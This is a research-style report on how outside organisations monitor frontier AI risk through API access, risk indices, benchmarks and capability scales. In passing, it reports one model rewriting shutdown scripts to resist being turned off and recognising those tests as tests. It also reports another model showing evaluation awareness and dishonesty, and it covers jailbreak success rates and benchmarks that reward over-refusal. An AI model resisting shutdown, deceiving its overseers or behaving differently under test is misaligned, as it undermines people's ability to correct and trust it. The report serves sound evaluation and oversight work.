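# Independent monitoring of AI risk by outsiders with only API access

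## Who monitors AI models from outside, and what an API lets them see

Independent monitors of AI risk are organisations that test AI models built by others and publish the results. They look mostly at frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The severe harms that concern them are help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it. Developers test for the same dangers and publish some of the results, but Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched its own Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025. Its launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, gives two reasons: developers' self-assessments lack a common standard and independent verification, and one-off tests by third parties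 do not track change over time.

An outside monitor is a body that rates models or developers without the developer's cooperation. Some monitors don't need to use a model. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates companies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the US non-profit METR, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. Monitors that rate the models themselves usually use the API, the paid interface that lets any customer's program send text to a model and receive its answer.

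### What an API gives and withholds

A customer's program sends a prompt and a few settings, such as the maximum length of the answer. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the API returns the text. Some providers also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token and the top alternatives. Some also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites the fine-tuning service for OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

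API customers cannot see a model's weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model), its activations (its internal activity while it computes) or its training data. Many models reason at length in writing before they answer, but the large US developers generally show customers only a summary of that reasoning. Customers can also use only the models the developer chooses to sell, which excludes unreleased models and "helpful-only" versions that have not been trained to refuse requests.

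Log-probabilities can reduce the number of queries a monitor needs to detect rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in a hundred tries. A monitor who sends the prompt 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.99 to the power of 100), and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a single token determines whether the answer is dangerous, a tester with log-probabilities could get the 1% figure from one reply. Without them, the monitor has to pay for many queries, and Charnock and colleagues note that providers' rate limits can keep a test too small for statistically significant results. Developers have a reason to limit access to log-probabilities, since an outsider can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

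### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can query the model and examine its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or some activations, and the ability to fine-tune the model on the tester's own data. White-box access gives full access to activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) and allows fine-tuning towards any goal the tester defines. These levels do not exactly separate customers from insiders, because an API that returns log-probabilities gives its customers a little grey-box access.

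Depth is only one part of what a tester needs. The same paper treats information about the model and time for the evaluation as separate matters, and combines model access and information into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, such as the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), a list of the safety measures in place and yes-or-no assurances about the developer's own tests. It might suit a minor update or a model of low risk.
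- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, such as the methods and error margins of internal tests and the accuracy of safety filters. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, up to full internal test reports and direct access to the filters. It might suit a step-change in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

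The levels address a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code asks developers that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but describes the standard only as "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

An ordinary API customer has less access than even AL1 provides. The scheme describes testers whom a developer has let in, and its black-box category includes querying the model before release, using helpful-only versions, seeing raw reasoning and switching filters off. It lists testing of the commercial product separately, under "no external access before deployment". Evaluators in that position "cannot reliably evaluate models", according to the scheme, because safeguards can hide the model's full capabilities and rate limits reduce the sample size.

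That verdict is right for finding the most that a closed model can do, but too harsh for other purposes. API access suits a monitor who wants to know what a malicious customer could get out of a product, because the monitor tests the same model and safeguards that the customer would use. Some of the minimal information is also public; the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing both its system prompts and its specifications of how models should behave. Outsiders can also have more time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A customer starts later but can keep testing for as long as the model is on sale.

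Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give outsiders more access than an API does. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model, look at its activations and retrain it without asking permission. This amounts to white-box access, though the training data and the developer's internal results usually remain private. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest US models are closed, so outsiders can often examine the Chinese ones more deeply. Deeper access matters because white-box tests have found dangerous capabilities that prompting missed.

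### Safeguards, and why a refusal hides capability

Two kinds of safeguards operate between a user's question and the answer. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model. They are part of its weights, though someone who can retrain an open-weight model may be able to remove them. System-level safeguards are filters and classifiers that the provider runs around the model to screen prompts before the model receives them and answers before they reach the user. The provider's filters don't apply when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

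Behind an API, the model's own refusals and the provider's filters act together, and a monitor may be unable to tell which of them stopped a request. This makes capability hard to measure. Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) has 100 questions on hazardous biology, and the model answers 30 correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 60. It scores 30, but it might know the answers to anywhere from 30 to 90 of the questions. A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, provided that the task was not in its training data. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, that a filter intervened, or that the tester worded the question badly.

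Monitors can narrow the range by counting refusals separately, by asking about harmless skills close to the harmful ones, or by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. The results of each method depend partly on the tester's skill at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test. Charnock and colleagues count this sensitivity among the main weaknesses of black-box work. Access to a model's raw reasoning would help monitors tell a refusal from an inability, but most customers of closed models do not have it.

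Testers who can run a model with and without its surrounding filters, or guardrails, can measure how much those filters matter. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tests a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek both ways. In tests of whether the model would resist being turned off, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Under jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

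The shutdown percentages may not carry over to real use, because Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of recognising this kind of test as a test. Even so, a monitor who saw only the guarded service would have reported a much better-behaved model than the one anybody can run at home.

### No cooperation, invitation and legal power

An outside tester can get access to a model in three ways. It can buy API access or download published weights without the developer's cooperation. It can test at the developer's invitation, on terms they both agree to. Or, if it is an authority with the legal power to do so, it can require the developer to give it access, as the European Commission's AI Office can under the EU's AI Act.

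A developer that hires an evaluator does not necessarily give it deeper access than an outsider has. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment just described, but Concordia AI carried it out as black-box testing through an API. Concordia AI says that its fee did not depend on the outcome and that DeepSeek could neither revise nor veto the findings. Concordia AI also rates DeepSeek on its own initiative, as one of the 15 developers covered by its monitoring platform.

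Government institutes are in a similar position. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, is responsible for making voluntary agreements with AI developers and assessing "adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By arrangement with the developers, CAISI and UK AISI have tested some US models with the safeguards switched off. Neither has the developer's help when it tests a Chinese model. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It later evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Readers who compare an institute's results for US and Chinese models need to know whether the developer helped with each test, because a lower score may reflect more limited access.

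Developers can also invite outside assessment under pressure. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. Such a request isn't legally binding, but a company may find it hard to refuse its own government. Rival developers are also outsiders to one another. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

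### The main monitors

NIST now lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 carry the older abbreviation, CAISI.

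The organisations in the table differ as much in what they rate as in how they gain access. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's industry ministry. Epoch AI, a US research organisation, measures general capability more than danger. Gray Swan, a US security company, keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains 78 model reports. UK AISI concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, and tracks chemistry and biology, cyber skills and autonomy in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. COMPL-AI, a European academic project from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, tests models against requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act.

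| Monitor | What it rates | By what access | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI (China) | Cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks | Public APIs; also by commission | Periodic reports since 2025 | Funding includes developers' fees (DeepSeek, 2026) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Seven areas, from cyber offence to self-replication | APIs and open weights | Occasional technical reports | Public funds |
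| CAICT (China) | Safety and security of language models | Mainly black-box | Test rounds since 2024 | Chinese state |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; security of foreign systems | Agreements with US developers; no cooperation from Chinese ones | Reports on single models; publication has stopped | US government, $10 million a year |
| METR (US) | Ability to carry out long tasks alone; safety policies | Public APIs; deeper access by invitation | Around major releases | Donations |
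| Epoch AI (US) | General capability, including mathematics | Mostly public APIs | Continually | Grants and commissions, including one from OpenAI |
| Center for AI Safety (US) | Capability and safety benchmarks | Mostly public APIs | As new models appear | Donations |
| Gray Swan (US) | Strength of safeguards; cheating by AI agents | Prompts and agent tasks | With each new release | A commercial company |
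| UK AISI (UK) | Chemistry and biology, cyber, autonomy, safeguards | Invitation; no cooperation for Chinese models | Around releases, plus trend reports | British government |
| EU AI Office (EU) | General-purpose models, chiefly those with systemic risk | Legal power | Case by case | EU budget |
| European academic groups | Varies; COMPL-AI rates fit with the AI Act | Public APIs and open weights | Irregularly | Universities, research grants and partners |

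Developer funding is the obvious threat to a monitor's independence, but public funding also comes with obligations. NIST says that CAISI's tasks, besides testing, include guarding US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. CAISI therefore judges foreign models while promoting the domestic industry. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to two White House officials.

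Critics fear that the centre might now alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps funding, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, so more funding would matter. The centre has stopped publishing its results, which makes the critics' fear harder to test, and in August members of Congress began to ask why it stopped.

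## Risk indices built from public benchmarks

Now that CAISI has stopped publishing, more of the public evidence comes from monitors outside government. Two of them, Concordia AI and the Center for AI Safety, each publish a risk index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. An index is easier to read than a list of test results, and readers can follow it over time. But its publisher has to decide which tests to include and how much each one counts, and those decisions can change which model looks most dangerous.

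### How Concordia AI builds its index

Concordia AI's platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas of risk. Three of these areas (cyber offence, biology and chemistry) are about misuse, where a person gets harmful help from a model. The fourth is loss of control.

That focus is unusual in China. In a November 2025 report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the state institute CAICT observed that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks. CAICT gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, whereas Concordia AI made loss of control one of its four areas. The platform leaves out some dangers, such as persuasion and collusion between models, that appear in a risk framework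 Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

In each area, Concordia AI uses capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks measure whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as finding a way to exploit a software flaw. Safety benchmarks measure whether it declines harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or answers honestly. Concordia AI uses the results to give each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score, then combines the two into a Risk Index for that area. The index rises with capability and falls with safety, so a powerful model with good safeguards can have a similar index to a weak model with poor ones.

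Concordia AI's launch post does not give the formula for combining the scores. The choice of formula matters a good deal, as the table shows using three models and two rules, all invented for this report.

| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Rule 1: capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100 | Rule 2: average of capability and (100 − safety) | On the Risk Pareto Frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | 22.5 | 57.5 | Yes |
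| B | 40 | 30 | 28.0 | 55.0 | Yes |
| C | 35 | 50 | 17.5 | 42.5 | No |

Model B is the most dangerous under the first rule, and model A is the most dangerous under the second. Both rules are reasonable, and we can't tell from the test results which is right, because that depends on a judgement about the world: how much extra safety is needed to offset extra capability.

The last column shows Concordia AI's other summary, the Risk Pareto Frontier, which avoids that judgement. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Model C is off it because B is more capable and less safe than C. A and B are both on it, since A is more capable but B is less safe.

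The frontier gives less information in return. The most capable model and the least safe model are always on it, even if the first has good safeguards and the second is weak. Being on the frontier is therefore a reason to look at a model more closely, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### The results for 2025

Concordia AI's first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and found record Risk Indices in all four areas. Over the previous year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control.

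These figures track a cumulative maximum, which rose in 2025. One unusually risky model can raise it, and safer models released later cannot lower it. The trends for separate model families were much more mixed. The index stayed low in every area for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. In the three misuse areas, it rose early and then fell for DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company MiniMax. It rose sharply in loss of control for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and steeply in biology for Tencent's Hunyuan.

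Growing capability seems to explain much of the rise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models and about the same on safety. They also made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier. When safety stays flat, a Risk Index rises simply because models get better at the tasks, so it adds little to a capability ranking.

The results of the individual benchmarks are more informative than the index:

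| Benchmark | What it measures | Result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge of cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 (vulnerability exploitation) | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises from "capture the flag" contests | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
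| LAB-Bench (cloning scenarios) | Planning cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench (SeqQA) | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Slight rise, little difference between models |
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused fewer than half |
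| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused over 80%; 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongREJECT | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

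A monitor would describe the state of biological safeguards quite differently depending on which of the two biology refusal tests it used. On SciKnowEval, 40% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful questions, compared with only 15% on SOSBench-Bio. The cyber tests also differ, with the top score growing by 28% on WMDP-Cyber, 60% on CyBench and 66% on CyberSecEval2.

Some findings hold regardless of which test is used. Most models refused too few harmful biology and chemistry questions on every refusal test, and refusal rates in chemistry had barely improved in a year. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for jailbreak resistance.

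Concordia AI also found that open-weight and closed models had broadly similar capability and safety scores, although the very best models were mostly closed and open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. Similar scores do not imply similar risk, because an open-weight model's Safety Score applies to the model as released, before anyone has removed its refusals.

### The split in early 2026

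Concordia AI published its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. Its main finding was that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated.

Other evidence supports the first half of that finding. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by an international group of experts, also found that models became more resistant to attack during 2025.

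Both sources report that safeguards can still be broken. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. According to the international report, skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance over ten attempts means about 6.7% per attempt (1 minus the tenth root of 0.5). A model could therefore block 93% of individual attacks, an excellent score on a benchmark that counts single attempts, and still fail against about half of the skilled attackers who try ten times.

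One likely reason for the split is that misuse is easier to guard against. Refusal training and filters can target a subject, such as pathogens, but dishonest answers can be about any subject, and a filter often can't catch them without information about what is true. Guardrails do help with some behavior relevant to loss of control, as in the shutdown tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The stagnation matters more because loss of control had the fastest-growing index in the 2025 figures. That index will keep rising if models keep getting more capable while their safety scores stay level.

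### How much of the 2026 jump comes from the models

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In an update on 12 August, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

That rise is much faster than the earlier results would suggest. At 50% a year, the fastest growth in the 2025 report, an index takes 1.7 years to double, and at 17% a year it takes 4.4 years. The platform was less than a year old when version 2.0 appeared. Either the danger from the models grew much faster than before, or the new version measures it differently, or both.

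The headline figure cannot separate these explanations, but a monitor can by scoring the same models with both versions. In an invented example, the riskiest model of 2025 scores 20 under the old method and 45 under the new one, while the riskiest model of 2026 scores 28 and 90. Comparing the old published figure with the new one shows a 4.5-fold rise, from 20 to 90. The rise is only 1.4-fold if both models are scored with the old method, and twofold if both are scored with the new one. The models did get riskier, but more than half of the apparent jump comes from the change of method.

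A risk index cannot fully separate real changes in risk from the effects of its method, because the choice of tests limits how much of a real change the index can show. WMDP-Cyber's top score was already 88.0 out of 100 in 2025, so no future model can raise it by more than 14%. The limit for CyberSecEval2 is 9%. CyBench's top score was 40.0, so it could still rise to 2.5 times that. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. An index built on nearly saturated tests will level off while models continue to improve. If a monitor replaces those tests with harder ones, the new index may then show a large, real rise that the old one would have missed.

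Such a rise can be large when the starting point is low. Models completed fewer than 5% of UK AISI's hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by 2025, at least an eightfold increase. The formula can also magnify changes. Under the first invented rule above, a fall in the Safety Score from 95 to 80 quadruples a model's index even if its capability has not changed.

Reading "severalfold" as several times the danger would therefore be a mistake, as would dismissing it as an artefact of the new version. The most useful evidence would be the same models' scores under both the old and new versions, along with the individual benchmark results. Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together, can also link an old set of tests to a harder new one.

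The threshold needs a similar explanation, because crossing it matters for policy only if it corresponds to an event outside the index, such as a model giving a novice enough help to carry out an attack. The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory takes this approach with red lines and early-warning indicators. The laboratory's own test results are not a fully separate check on Concordia AI's, because the two organizations collaborated on the framework and, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports, Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to the laboratory's results.

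### The AI Dashboard's risk index

The Center for AI Safety launched its AI Dashboard in late 2025. The dashboard ranks models on text, vision and risk. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, the Risk Index is the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower figure is safer:

- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test measures how useful a model is to someone asking dual-use biology questions, meaning questions with both beneficial and harmful applications.
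- Agent Red Teaming measures how well a model resists jailbreaks.
- The miscalibration part of Humanity's Last Exam compares how confident a model is on hard academic questions with how often it is right.
- MASK measures how easily pressure makes a model give answers it knows to be false.
- Machiavelli measures scheming, exploitation and deception in text-based scenarios.
- TextQuests Harm measures how often a model chooses harmful actions in text adventure games.

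At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, with an average risk score of 33.6. Weak capability does not explain its low score, since it averaged second place in the two capability rankings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both of those rankings but came ninth for safety.

Claude did well on both the dashboard and Concordia AI's platform. Concordia AI found low Risk Indices for the whole Claude family in 2025, and the dashboard ranked a newer Claude model first. The results for Gemini are also compatible, as it was not among the families that Concordia AI found consistently strong against jailbreaks. This is some evidence that the differences between developers are real, but it is weaker than two fully independent results would be, because both monitors use MASK and reward models for refusing.

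Concordia AI's index combines capability with safety, while the dashboard's risk index measures almost entirely how a model behaves. A small model that knows little about biology but tries to answer any question would do badly on most of the dashboard's tests, but Concordia AI's index could rate it a minor risk because its answers would help so little. This makes Concordia AI's index more relevant to a government worried about mass-casualty attacks and the dashboard more useful to a company choosing a model for its customers.

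The dashboard's risk index also differs in coverage, with no separate test of cyber or chemical capability and at least three of its six tests on deception or harmful choices by the model. In Gemini 3 Pro's safety report, Google acknowledged risky behavior in areas including cybersecurity, for which it said it had added protections. The index, which ranks the model ninth, does not measure that problem directly.

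The Center runs every test itself, so the conditions are the same for all models. This makes its results easier to compare than developers' own reports, but readers still need to know who is doing the ranking. Concordia AI's account of a July 2025 meeting of scientists lists the Center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser to xAI, one of the competing developers.

### What an average can hide

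The dashboard's simple average gives each of its six tests a weight of one-sixth, so overconfidence on academic questions counts as much as willingness to help with dangerous virology. Suppose one model scores 90 on the virology test, where a higher score is worse, and 20 on each of the other five, while a second model scores 35 on all six. The first would average 31.7 and the second 35. The first would therefore rank as safer than both the second and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 33.6, although it answers nearly every dangerous virology question. If the virology test counted double, the order of the two hypothetical models would reverse, because the first would score 40 and the second would still score 35.

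This problem is worse for severe risks, because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A model that would help a terrorist make a virus is no less dangerous for being honest and well calibrated. Concordia AI partly avoids the problem by reporting a separate index for each of its four areas, though each index still combines several tests.

According to Concordia AI, CAICT evaluated 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated them medium risk overall, with one model rated controllable, three low, nine medium and two high. When testers asked for code in ordinary language, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Someone deciding whether to release such a model would learn much more from those two percentages than from the overall rating.

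### From test scores to actual harm

Many benchmarks measure what a model knows, but an attacker needs more than knowledge. WMDP, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions. UK AISI found that knowledge alone is far from sufficient for expert-level laboratory support, which also involves planning experiments and working out why they failed. Some of Concordia AI's biology tests, such as BioLP-Bench, cover troubleshooting, so this limitation applies less to them. Still, a model can beat experts at finding a mistake in a written protocol without being able to guide a beginner through the work.

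Cyber benchmarks have a similar weakness. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in 2025 that existing tests often made hacking too easy or artificial. Their benchmark, PACEbench, includes networks of several machines, attacks that need a chain of steps, and real defences. The seven models they tested could exploit some single flaws but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls. These results from 2025 don't show what current models can do, but they do show that a high score on isolated exercises can overstate a model's ability to carry out a whole attack.

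Loss of control is even harder to measure, because monitors can't wait for models to escape their operators' control and count how often it happens. They use proxies instead. Concordia AI calls honesty an important proxy and an early warning sign, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities, actions or intentions. That is a sensible reason to track MASK scores, but a model might lie under pressure in a conversation without having any aim that conflicts with its operators' aims, and a model with such an aim might still be honest in most tests.

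Tests of specific skills have the opposite gap, since they show what a model can do but not whether it would do it. UK AISI's RepliBench measures skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were fairly good at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The institute warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to unprompted. It still defends the test as useful evidence about autonomy, and this is probably the best defence of proxies in general, because they can reveal a trend before there is any harm to count.

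Models may also recognise these tests, as DeepSeek V4 Pro often did in the shutdown scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 topped the dashboard's safety ranking. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic's own audit found the model measurably safer than earlier ones, but also found a tendency towards evaluation awareness and dishonesty. The audit gives a reason to doubt that text games and staged scenarios can measure how such a model behaves in real use, though it doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong.

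Refusal tests can also reward unhelpfulness, since a model that declined every question would get a perfect refusal rate on SOSBench and SciKnowEval. The dashboard's virology questions are dual-use, so a model improves its rank by refusing to help vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Concordia AI's ten launch findings include several refusal rates for harmful questions but none for harmless ones, so readers cannot tell a careful model from an unhelpful one.

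When a Risk Index includes capability, refusals can lower it in two ways. They can hide part of a model's knowledge, which lowers its Capability Score, and refusing harmful requests raises its Safety Score. A jailbreak would undo both effects, so the index is most likely to understate the danger of a capable model whose safety depends mainly on refusals. Counting refusals separately would reduce this error, and a matched set of harmless questions would identify models that refuse too much.

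## Putting models on one capability scale

A risk index that includes capability needs a capability measure that stays comparable from year to year. A single benchmark can't provide that for long, because benchmarks saturate. In April 2026, CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside three US models. All four scored at least 90% on each of three mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguished them. On a harder programming test, their scores ranged from 41% to 78%.

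Monitors replace saturated tests with harder ones, so no model has a score on every test. Few people would pay to run a 2023 model on a 2026 hacking test that it is sure to fail. A simple average of each model's available scores would favour the models that were run on easier tests.

Item response theory (IRT) gets around this problem as long as the models' tests overlap. Suppose an old model took tests X and Y, and a new model took Y and Z. Their results on Y show how far apart the models are, which lets us compare the difficulty of X and Z even though no model took both. CAISI linked 35 models through 16 benchmarks in this way. IRT can also work when a model takes only part of a test. CAISI used it to estimate V4 Pro's score on its full set of hacking exercises from a sample of them.

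### How item response theory scores a model

Psychologists developed IRT for exams. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

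The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their capabilities. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because only differences affect the odds.

CAISI converts θ into points like those of the Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point gap means tenfold odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high (10 to the power of 460/400). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93% of the time. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420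 and 500 points, which means odds 11 to 18 times as high.

Fourteenfold odds on every task look much less dramatic in a benchmark score. The table applies the formula to three invented tasks.

| Invented task | V4 Pro solves it | GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Hard | 5% | 43% |
| Average | 50% | 79% |

The averages differ by less than 30 percentage points because V4 Pro can trail only slightly on the easy task, and GPT-5.5 still fails the hard one more than half the time. These averages are close to real results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

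The one-parameter model describes each AI model with a single number, θ, so a model with a higher θ should do better on every task. Real models have strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, 199 points above V4 Pro, but V4 Pro beat it on all three mathematics tests. The differences were small and each test had only 30 to 58 problems, so the differences may be due to chance. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well.

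### From a score gap to a lag in months

CAISI plots the scores of successive frontier models against their release dates and fits one trend line for the US and another for China. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or the time since the US frontier was at the level China's best model has just reached. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, which is also about how long before V4 Pro OpenAI had released GPT-5, a model that performed about as well.

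Dividing the score gap by the leader's monthly gain in score also gives an estimate of the lag. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro and scored 460 points higher, so a lag of eight months implies that the US frontier was rising by about 58 points a month. This rate is rough because GPT-5.5 may not lie exactly on the trend line. If the US frontier had risen twice as fast, the same gap would have been a lag of four months.

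DeepSeek's own figures imply a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. At 58 points a month, the six months between the two estimates amount to roughly 350 points, or 12 times the margin of error on V4 Pro's score. Chance can't explain a disagreement that large, but the choice of tests can, as CAISI's results on the nine benchmarks show:

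| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
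| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On the last six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. On the first three, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. Someone who saw only the last six would conclude that DeepSeek had caught up with a two-month-old US model.

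### Private tests and a suite fixed in advance

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out benchmarks, whose tasks stay private so that models cannot train on them. A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the answers, or because its developer trained it on very similar tasks. Neither would help it much on a held-out test. The two software tests give the closest comparison in the table. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench.

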